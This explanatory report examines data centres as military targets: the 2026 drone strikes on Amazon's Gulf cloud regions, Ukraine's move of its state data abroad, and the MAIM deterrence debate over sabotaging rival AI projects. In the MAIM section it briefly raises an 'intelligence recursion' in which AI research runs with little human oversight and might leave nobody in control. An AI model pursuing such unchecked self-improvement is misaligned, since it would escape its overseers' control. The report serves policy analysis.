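# Data centres as military targets, on the ground and in orbit

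## What a data centre is and why an armed force would attack one

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for people and organisations elsewhere. By October 2026, there had been months of attacks on data centres in two wars. That month, Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026) reported that Mehdi Paryavi, an adviser to the United Nations, had warned that data centres are now prime military targets and that Europe should rethink where it builds them. Bloomberg reported the same month that experts expect the attacks to continue, and that attacks on the AI data centres now planned for orbit could leave enough debris to make important parts of space unusable.

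A strike on the ground can destroy servers and interrupt services, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out, whereas an attack in orbit can threaten unrelated satellites for years. Some specialists were already worried in April, according to The Washington Times (2026), that data centres in space would be attractive targets for an adversary with anti-satellite weapons (any means of disabling or destroying a satellite). But both warnings hold only if an armed force has good reason to disable a data centre, and that depends on what the data centre does and for whom.

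### Servers, power, cooling and network links

The servers stand in long rows of racks. Servers for AI work contain specialised chips, many thousands of which are wired together to train a model (adjust it step by step on large amounts of data) or run a finished one for its users. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". Everything else in the building supports the servers. Electricity comes from the grid, with batteries and generators in reserve. Nearly all of it becomes heat, which the cooling system removes, often with water. Fibre-optic cables connect the servers to one another and to the outside world.

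The largest sites can span hundreds of acres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Data Centers in Space Could Enable Golden Dome*, and they strain local supplies of electricity and water. The Star's *UN* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency estimates all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects them to use 950 by 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand.

Most organisations that depend on data centres rent computing over a network from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead of owning a data centre themselves. This arrangement is known as the cloud, and these companies are called hyperscale providers because of the size of their sites. A bank, a hospital, a ministry and an army may all use the same provider, and their work may run in the same building.

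### Why the design suits accidents better than attacks

The Intercept, an American news site, explains that a provider sells its service by region, each made up of many data centres, and that customers usually pick the nearest region to keep delays short. The provider divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power and network. It keeps the zones apart so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. Careful customers keep copies of their systems in several zones so that if one fails, the others take over its work.

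A bank that needs 100 servers to handle its payments might rent 50 in each of a region's three zones, 150 in all. If one zone fails, the remaining 100 servers can still handle every payment. If two fail, 50 remain, and half the payments have to wait.

If accidents put each zone out of action on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, the bank will lose a single zone about once a year, and its customers will notice nothing. The chance of losing two or more on the same day is about three in a million, or once in some 900 years. Having 50% more servers than it needs therefore protects the bank almost completely against such accidents.

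The calculation holds only if the zones fail independently, but a single decision can send weapons at all three on the same day. If each zone then has an even chance of going down, there are eight equally likely outcomes. At least two zones are lost in four of them, so the chance of a serious failure that day is one in two. These figures are invented and real ones would differ, but with any plausible numbers a serious failure would still be more likely on the day of an attack than through unrelated accidents. A wrecked hall can also take months to rebuild, whereas a power cut typically ends within hours, and the region has no spare capacity until the rebuilding is finished.

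*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits providers with advanced cybersecurity and contingency plans for natural disasters, but finds that they conceived their sites as commercial enterprises, without military threats in mind. After drones hit its sites in the Gulf in March 2026, Amazon advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. That helps customers who already have a copy of their data abroad, or can still reach the data to make one, and whose national law lets it leave the country. RUSI doubts that the law is flexible enough everywhere.

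### Cutting off military computing

The most direct reason to attack a data centre is that the enemy's armed forces use it. Modern forces collect more sensor data than their staffs can read, and they want software to sort it, combine it and propose targets. Breaking Defense's *Despite peak hype, orbital data centers for AI not yet ready* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's top AI official, Cameron Stanley, on the "insatiable appetite" for such tools. UNIDIR judges that only the commercial cloud providers can currently supply computing power on the scale required. As a result, dual-use computing, in which the same infrastructure serves civilian and military customers, has grown.

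A fair amount of military cloud use is on the public record. Ukraine's forces manage the battlefield through Delta, a system that runs on a public cloud. RUSI notes that Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the United States military. Israel used AI tools in the cloud during its war in Gaza. The largest known arrangement is the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion contract shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon says it provides "greater lethality".

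Israel's counterpart is Project Nimbus, under which Amazon and Google supply cloud services across the Israeli government. The Intercept reports that its users include civilian agencies, the Ministry of Defense and state-owned weapons companies. The contract is usually valued at $1.2 billion. *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Bloomberg report, gives that figure but mentions only Amazon and describes the contract as one for AI services to the army. That description is too narrow, since much of the Israeli state uses Nimbus. The summary also cites experts who say the contract explains why Iran chose Amazon's buildings. They add that Microsoft and Google more often lease space in the Gulf from local operators, which makes them less obvious targets.

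Contracts of this kind show that an army uses a company, but not which building the army's work runs in, and outsiders have almost no way of finding out. Some facilities are kept separate for military use. Microsoft reserves two of its American cloud regions for the Pentagon alone, and Amazon has similar ones in places it does not disclose. But military work can also share a cloud with civilian work. Google says that the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and smaller networks with no connection to the internet, depending on how sensitive the data is, and that even some top-secret work can run in Google's own managed data centres.

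Providers do not publish lists of their clients or say where they run each client's work, and they can move that work from one site to another with little or no interruption. The companies themselves do not know everything about this work. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often "technically opaque, even to providers themselves". Google executives had worried internally that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their services.

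An attacker who wants to disrupt military computing mostly has to guess which data centres support it. Iranian state television said the strikes on Amazon's sites were meant to highlight their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. But UNIDIR found no public information on whether those sites contributed to military operations, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did. RUSI concludes that Iran could have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken American or Israeli forces, and was mainly sending a message to those who support them. Even a correct guess might achieve little, because an army that has copies of its systems in other regions can carry on from there.

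An attacker that cannot tell which building matters may treat every building of a military contractor as suspect. In March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of dozens of facilities in the region, belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". Military work can also run in a neutral country, and UNIDIR warns that a belligerent might, at least in theory, feel compelled to strike there to deny its enemy the use of cloud services. Iran is not alone in regarding infrastructure as a target. Major General Philippe Adam, the French space commander, told a panel in London that infrastructure serves everybody "but it's also a target in times of war", according to an article on data centres in orbit by the technology site VKTR.

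Whether the laws of war permit such a strike is a separate matter, and turns on what the building is doing at the time.

### Disrupting an economy

An attacker can hurt an economy by striking a data centre that banks, shops and government offices rely on, without knowing what any particular server is doing.

The immediate harm from a strike is the outage. RUSI describes significant disruption to payments, banking and consumer services in the Emirates and the wider region. In *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* (Kitson, 2026), Paryavi goes further, saying that recent attacks crippled banking systems and medical centres and in effect paralysed national economies. The claim about economies looks too strong, at least for the Gulf. Industry experts in UNN say that a minute of downtime can cost any organisation millions, which may be true of a large bank or an exchange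 but plainly isn't true of most organisations. They also say that damage to even one node can paralyse banks and government agencies. That can happen to customers that kept everything in one place, but those with copies in several zones should survive the loss of one, so the harm depends a good deal on how customers had set up their systems before the strike.

Attacks also do slower harm by discouraging investment. The Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies as they try to depend less on oil and gas. They offered cheap land and energy and a reputation as a calm place to do business. Drone attacks damage that reputation even when they miss the servers. UNN reports that rising insurance premiums and the risk of destruction are deterring investors, and that this threatens Saudi and Emirati plans to become world centres of AI. RUSI is more reserved about the harm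 and points out that the Gulf still has cheap energy, sovereign wealth and a position between East and West.

A strike on any foreign company's data centre, such as one of Alibaba's, would frighten investors, but RUSI argues that Iran has a further reason to choose American technology companies. They drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so the United States would bear some of the economic cost along with the United Arab Emirates. Each drone aimed at a data centre may also use up an interceptor that the defender would rather keep. Strikes can also leave people unable to pay for anything, which RUSI counts as a separate purpose because it makes them feel the war's effects directly.

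This motive fits the Gulf strikes best. The attacker needs no secret knowledge and can read the results in the news.

### Setting back a rival's AI

A state might also attack a data centre to slow another state's development of AI. Unlike most software, a leading AI model requires a very large number of chips running for a long time, in buildings that are expensive and slow to replace. Kitson reports Paryavi's figure of $25 billion for a single facility. The UN Economic Commission for Europe says, in JURIST's *AI data centers pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide, UNECE says*, that building a data centre and connecting it to the grid takes two to five years, and that some of the transmission lines that supply it take more than ten.

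This motive is already hard to separate from the military one. Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly helped to speed up American airstrikes against Iran, and it was built in part with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre. The Intercept asked whether that makes the site the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, replied that past use would not settle the question, but that the site could be a target if it were currently training a model for use in military operations.

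Such an attack would reduce a rival's capacity to train its next model and to run the present one for many users at once. It would not remove the models the rival already has, because a trained model is a file and its owner can keep copies elsewhere. The International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres' electricity use will grow from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours in five years, or about 14 per cent a year. If a country lost a tenth of its compute and its compute then grew at that rate, it would recover the loss in about nine months. This is a crude estimate, because the forecast covers every kind of data centre. Compute for AI is growing faster than the total, which would shorten the delay. But a training run needs many chips working closely together, so losing one very large site could do disproportionate harm.

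There is little evidence that any belligerent has yet acted on this motive. RUSI does not list it among the reasons for the Gulf strikes, though it acknowledges that its list may be incomplete. In UNN's account, the threat to Gulf AI plans comes through insurers and investors, so the harm is mainly economic. Even Paryavi, whose warning centres on AI, argues that adversaries want to disrupt a state's military and financial capabilities, and that data centres matter because AI now supports both.

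## Before 2026: the first attacks and the proposals to strike AI data centres

Russia targeted a data centre four years before the strikes in the Gulf. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), published four months into the Russian invasion, reports that a Ukrainian government data centre was among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles.

### Ukraine moves its data abroad

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law barred public authorities from keeping data in the public cloud. A week before Russia invaded on 24 February, every government system still ran on servers in government buildings, within reach of missiles and artillery. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, and his colleagues in parliament saw the danger, and parliament changed the law on 17 February. Within ten weeks of the invasion, Fedorov's ministry and more than 90 digital officers across the government had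 worked with Microsoft to move many of the state's most important systems to the cloud, in data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft committed $107 million of free services to the effort, which covered 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies.

Microsoft wrote that Russia "targeted" the data centre, but did not say in its account of the move where the building stood, whether the missile hit it or what the government lost. Parliament acted only a week before the invasion and the transfer took up to ten weeks, so a good part of the data was probably still in Ukraine when the first missiles fell.

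Meanwhile, Russian hackers were attacking the government's own servers with wipers, programs that erase every disk they reach. Microsoft saw several waves of destructive cyberattacks, against 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies in all. It says the move to the cloud is one reason missiles and wipers did so little to stop the state from working. Microsoft sells cloud services and had an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds whether or not we trust Microsoft. A government with a current copy of its tax records in another country can lose its data centre at home and still collect taxes. Russia would have had to attack a country it was not at war with to destroy the copy as well.

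This lesson conflicts with a common peacetime policy. Some governments had been gathering their data into "sovereign" data centres, which are specialised sites under local control and inside national borders. In a war, this leaves the data in a few buildings within the enemy's range. Microsoft argued that a government then needs to be able to move its data abroad quickly and keep using it from there. The law has to permit the move in advance, because another country's parliament may have less than a week's warning of an attack. The network links out of the country also have to survive so that government offices can reach the data.

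Egypt Independent, a Cairo news site, overlooks the Ukrainian case when it describes physical attacks on data centres as unique to 2026. RUSI makes the narrower claim that the Gulf strikes were the first use of physical force against the public cloud. This is consistent with the Ukrainian case, because that building held the state's own servers. Russia attacked them as part of the Ukrainian government, and AI was not a reason for the attack.

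### Yudkowsky's airstrike

The idea that a state might bomb a data centre because of the AI being trained there grew out of a debate over whether people could keep control of a very advanced AI. It reached a wide audience in 2023, when TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone used present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, it would most likely kill everyone, so in his view it hardly matters which country builds one first.

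He proposed that states shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, and agree on a ceiling for the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The ceiling would fall over time as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Governments and armies would not be exempt. States would track every GPU sold, and if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear powers in the agreement should also say openly that they would accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from large training runs.

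Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. The headline slightly overstates his position, since accepting some risk of war is different from wanting one, but he does rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

The disagreement is mostly about probabilities. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone. Counting only people alive now, an airstrike that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth up to two points of added risk of nuclear war. For someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, an airstrike could cut the risk by far more than one point, and so justify a much greater risk of war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction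 at one in ten thousand would accept an added risk of war of at most two in ten thousand, even if the airstrike were certain to prevent extinction. An attack on a nuclear power's territory would probably carry a higher risk than that.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 three Americans also arrived at the idea of an airstrike on a data centre, but by different reasoning. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, they expect states to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects out of self-interest, even without a worldwide ban or agreement that AI will kill everyone. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under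 which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

The argument begins with what superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would do for a state that had it while its rivals did not. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any one weapon than about how quickly such a state could invent new ones. Eventually, even its rivals' nuclear weapons might not deter it. A state with a small lead could gain this advantage through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one.

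The next premise is that rivals will foresee this and that promises will not calm them. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even allies would have reason to worry, since a recursion with little human oversight might leave nobody in control of the result.

Rivals also have the means to act. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If all this is right, a state that bids for dominance must expect sabotage before it succeeds, and so has good reason to hold back or negotiate.

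The sabotage would come in steps, to give the other side a chance to back down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, describes a ladder that rises from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Bombing a data centre is the last step aimed at the AI project itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain this ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities and open them to some form of inspection. They also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

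Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, assigns probabilities to the steps of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

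The 25 per cent is the chance that the first two steps happen and the United States also gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI by at least six months, but by his definitions the first two steps are enough for such a delay, and their probabilities multiply to 42 per cent. Both figures rest on one analyst's judgement, and neither is a forecast of bombing. Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with hacking, followed by hiring criminals to cut cables or blow up buildings, assassinating researchers, firing missiles and finally using nuclear weapons. He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods near the end of the list.

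### Seeing a rival's progress in time

A threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if the state making it can tell which projects are dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are much harder to spot. Senior officials in Washington professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for considerably less than its American rivals spent. A state could just as easily make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that is stockpiling chips only for a national cloud service. Because each side knows that the other might attack on a suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

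Hendrycks has offered fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, a step that would justify sabotage. Abecassis replies that this step comes very late, when there may be little time left to react. AI also speeds up research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a developer crosses the line. He also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to win a state the right to inspect its rival's projects, but without inspections the state does not know when to carry out the threat.

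Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about timing by saying that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested this threat by taking down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a blackout, and the only doubt would be whether it was bad enough to justify a nuclear response. A breakthrough inside a laboratory might go unnoticed, and a vague threat wouldn't help a state detect it.

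### Moving or hiding the training

Even a well-timed attack might not stop the project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a developer could train a model across many sites, hide a data centre underground, or resume the work elsewhere after losing a building. Abecassis writes that if hackers corrupt a training run, the developer can return to the last good copy of the model. He adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and AI chips are spread across more kinds of equipment and more owners. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles. In the war games he knew of, American and Chinese sabotage slowed the other side's AI but never halted it.

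That fits the rough estimate that a country would take nine months to replace a lost tenth of its compute. A delay that long could still decide a close race, but the attacker would have to keep striking to prolong it.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the RAND research institute. The objection is that a state that halts its programme out of fear loses about as much as a state whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state with a one in ten chance of finishing despite the sabotage. If failure leaves the state no worse off than giving up would, trying is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing. The threat deters the state only if failure would leave it more than about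 11 worse off than giving up.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using deterrence theory, which separates denial (making the attempt fail) from punishment (retaliating with harm even if the attempt succeeds). If sabotage can only delay a project, it doesn't deny enough to deter, so the threat has to expand to punishment, a more dangerous kind of threat that means attacking things other than AI.

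Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the doctrine would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to protect its data centres with money and effort it could otherwise spend on research. If it also refused inspections, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Rivals could also push developers towards safer methods by threatening the riskiest ones most severely. All of that seems plausible, but it would only slow the race and improve warning, whereas "assured malfunction" implies that the project would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that no state would in practice press on at all costs against such a response. They offer this as a belief about how governments behave, and the history of nuclear programmes under threat gives some reason to doubt it.

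### Whether a strike would start a wider war

Wildeford and Delaney think that a state might be too frightened to carry out the threat. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile on American soil would be a more serious provocation. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear war, and if Washington expects them to, it can ignore the threat. Delaney adds in his later review that a limited strike might look larger than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the rest of the economy and to the armed forces.

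In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state pursuing total dominance through AI is the aggressor, and that a rival that sabotages the project is defending itself. They expect opinion to accept this view as governments understand the danger, much as it came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But this argument may not restrain a government whose territory has just come under missile attack. They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the doctrine was meant for China and the United States, which both have them.

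They are more convincing when they say that much of the danger would exist anyway. Two nuclear powers racing towards a technology that each believes could end its independence would be tempted to attack even without a written doctrine. The remaining dispute is whether openly agreed steps and inspections would make that temptation easier to manage, or whether talk of sabotage would make it seem normal.

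The dispute also bears on how to build a data centre. Delaney argues that someone who wants MAIM to work should favour remote sites and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and, if necessary, sabotage it without missiles. Someone who would rather see the United States win the race should fortify data centres and spread the training out. RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives closer to the second course. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole AI industry more resilient without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, in place of threats of preventive war. Abecassis, by contrast, would have states draw the line much earlier, at the making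 of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This is close to Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power.

### How the attacks of 2026 differed

When attacks on data centres became common, the attackers had more familiar reasons. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from a British organisation that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October. Iran said it struck Amazon's sites because they supported enemy forces, but it may have been mistaken. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) quotes researchers at the law journal Just Security, who noted that cloud companies must keep American government and military data in the United States or on its military bases, and that moving it to Amazon's sites in the Gulf would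 need special authorisation. Even if Iran was wrong, it attacked the sites because it believed they were supporting a war already under way, and its stated reasons did not include a future superintelligence.

Egypt Independent reports that the United States responded by attacking an Iranian data centre. This kind of retaliation is not part of MAIM, in which a state acts because it fears a rival's project, whether or not the rival has attacked anything.

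Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had imagined states at peace, each watching the other's most advanced project and starting with the quietest forms of sabotage. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, names Vladimir Putin as a leader who might threaten sabotage because he has little chance of getting superintelligent AI first. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine was already in its fifth year when attacks on data centres became frequent in the war. Although Ukraine's strikes reached Russian AI computing, CEOBS cites the disruption of the economy and daily life as evidence of the targets' value.

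The 2026 attacks weaken one objection to MAIM, though they do not test its central claim that fear of sabotage would keep a state from racing for superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney had written that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, and that this would have to change before the doctrine could work. Delaney later allowed that such attacks would seem less outlandish if a war had already broken out, and in 2026 states at war carried them out repeatedly. In Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), the researcher Sam Winter-Levy predicts that they will become more common as AI grows more important, and will spread beyond the Middle East. If data centres are attacked because of their role in AI, later targets may look more like the ones that Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind.

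## Strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Iran from March 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next afternoon, something hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and set it on fire. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recorded the attack almost hour by hour in its public log of service faults. Amazon at first expected to repair the damage within hours, but in mid-November the log still listed two whole AWS regions as disrupted.

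### Two zones lost within 18 hours

AWS's region in the Emirates has three availability zones. The first impact was in zone 2 at about 16:30 local time on 1 March. The fire brigade cut all power to the building, including the backup generators meant to keep it running if the grid fails, and Amazon had to wait for permission to switch the power back on.

For the rest of that day the region mostly worked as designed. The outage did not affect customers who ran copies of their systems in several zones, and S3, Amazon's file storage service, worked normally. Customers who had kept everything in zone 2 had to rebuild from backups elsewhere. High demand for servers in the other zones made some types hard to get, and some commands for managing network addresses failed across the region. Customers could again move a public internet address from a failed server in zone 2 to a working one at about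 06:00 on 2 March.

They had about four hours to do it before zone 3 lost power too. Servers already running in zone 1 kept going, but nobody could start a new one anywhere in the region. Amazon designed S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone. With two down, many attempts to store or fetch files failed, as did requests to DynamoDB, a database that other Amazon services depend on. The website and command-line tools that customers use to control their systems also broke down while Amazon was urging customers to move out.

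The bank in the earlier example would have had only its 50 servers in zone 1, half of what it needed, and could not have rented more.

In Bahrain, AWS began investigating a fault in one zone at 08:56 local time on 2 March, three minutes before it began investigating the new trouble in the Emirates. The other Bahraini zones kept running, and customers could move their work there.

At first, Amazon mentioned only power problems and "objects" that had struck the building in zone 2. It would not confirm an Iranian attack and referred questions to its dashboard, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Nearly 36 hours after the first impact, it announced that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged that one too. The strikes caused structural damage and cut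 off power, and in some cases water from the firefighting did further damage.

According to RUSI, drones hit both Emirati sites before sunrise on 1 March, and debris damaged the Bahraini site the same morning. AWS's times are more reliable, because they come from the operator and a customer's record agrees with them. Snowflake, an American data company whose service runs in the region, reported in its incident notice *AWS* (2026) that its outage began at 16:25 local time. AWS puts the first strike at 4:30 in the morning, US Pacific time. This may be why RUSI placed the strikes before sunrise.

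### What customers lost

The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that the damage impaired services that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on. Snowflake warned its own customers, some of whom may never have dealt with Amazon, that they might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage their data. *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that several Amazon services were still unavailable or disrupted in the UAE and Bahrain on 11 March. AWS's log now lists more than 130 disrupted services in the UAE, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models.

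Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing:

| Date of notice | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | Not yet damaged |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | Amazon cannot restore data held only in zone 2; work continues on the other two zones | Amazon cannot restore data held only in this region; next update in early 2027 |

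On 30 April 2026, Amazon announced that its Bahrain cloud region was unavailable and that its Emirates region could not reliably support customers' applications. It suspended the relevant billing in both regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page from an outage-tracking service, wrongly shows the incident as resolved on 21 April.

On 2 March Amazon described zone 1 of the Emirates as working normally, but by September it counted that zone among those affected. It has not explained the change. Iranian drones and missiles hit its sites in the two countries several times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, so a later strike may have hit zone 1. The zone may also have failed because it depended on the other two zones.

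Amazon says that most customers have resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers in Bahrain had about a month to do this. Only one zone failed in March, and Amazon advised customers to copy their data out of the region while the others were still running. When a second zone failed in April, the whole region became unavailable. MongoDB, which runs databases for its customers on Amazon's servers, reported in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* that customers could then no longer change their databases in Bahrain, move them elsewhere or restore them from a backup there, and that nothing could be done for data that existed only in that region. Amazon confirmed the loss in September.

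On the first afternoon in the Emirates, operators could still move work to other facilities in the same region. By the next morning customers needed another region, which for many of them meant another country. Customers legally required to keep their data at home were in the worst position, because the only place they could keep a copy was under attack. These events count against a reassuring view that was common in the first days. James Shires, co-director of the think tank Virtual Routes, told Desmarais that if a drone put a whole data centre out of action, its operator could move the work to other facilities in the same region "without too much of an issue", limited only by laws that keep some data inside a country.

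### Whether Iran aimed at Amazon

Amazon described what had hit its buildings but did not say whether they had been targeted. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks, and English-language sources give two versions of their stated reason. The Intercept writes that the Guards wanted to highlight the sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, while Desmarais and RUSI both write that they wanted to identify that role. The first version implies that the Guards believed the sites had such a role, whereas the second may mean that they hoped to find out, perhaps by watching what stopped working. The difference may only be one of translation, but the second version fits RUSI's judgement that Iran probably did not know whether the buildings were used for military work.

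RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two sites in the Emirates. Iran had struck other targets in the Gulf with fairly high precision, and its Shahed attack drones can readily hit something as large as a data centre. RUSI also points to the list of targets that Tasnim published afterwards.

The list is the weakest part of this case because it appeared on 11 March, ten days after the first strike, and so cannot show what Iran intended on 1 March. The Guards' claim has the same weakness, since it is easy to take credit for a hit that has already happened. The damage is better evidence, because drones directly struck sites in two separate zones, and the zones failed more than 17 hours apart. Stray drones or falling debris are unlikely to have caused this damage.

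The evidence that the Bahraini site was targeted is much less clear. UNIDIR counts it as a target along with the other two. But Amazon reported only a strike nearby, RUSI and Desmarais attribute the damage to debris from that strike, and Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) describes a drone landing near the building. These accounts are consistent with either an attack on Amazon that narrowly missed or an attack on something else. The sites in Bahrain and the Emirates failed almost simultaneously, which suggests that the drones came in one wave. But Iran was sending swarms of drones at the Gulf in those days, and the drone in Bahrain may have had a different target.

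UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. The strikes on the Emirati sites are enough to support that description, whatever happened in Bahrain.

It is also unclear who chose the targets. RUSI says a junior commander may have done so without orders from what remained of the leadership, but considers this largely irrelevant to the strategic reasons for such a strike. It did matter for predicting further strikes, because a decision by one officer might not have been repeated. A month later the Guards removed that doubt by announcing that they would attack technology companies.

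### Reported strikes inside Iran

Attacks on data centres in Iran itself are much less well documented. Egypt Independent reported that the United States responded to Iran's strikes by attacking an Iranian data centre. RUSI writes that the United States and Israel have attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran and targeted its digital infrastructure both physically and by hacking. It mentions this in passing, while discussing whether Iran's own strikes were lawful, and gives no site or date. "Digital infrastructure" could also mean a telephone exchange, a cable or a government network.

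The attacks on Iran may have been more numerous or more harmful than the limited public record suggests. Amazon had a commercial reason to publish its losses, because its customers had to decide whether to leave. A government at war has no such reason and may well prefer to hide its losses.

It is unclear which side first attacked a data centre in this war. If the American strike was a response, as Egypt Independent reports, Iran did so before the United States. RUSI does not say whether the attacks it mentions came before or after 1 March. If American or Israeli forces had already hit Iranian servers by then, Iran's choice of Amazon as a target would look more like retaliation in kind. The evidence supports a reported American strike on one data centre and a wider campaign against Iran's digital infrastructure, but is not enough to count the sites or estimate the damage.

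### Named companies and a second strike in Bahrain

On 1 April the Revolutionary Guards announced that they would begin targeting American technology companies in the Middle East. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*, they named 18 firms, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla. The list also included a non-American company, the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42. Tasnim's list in March had described facilities as suitable targets, but this time the Guards said they intended to attack.

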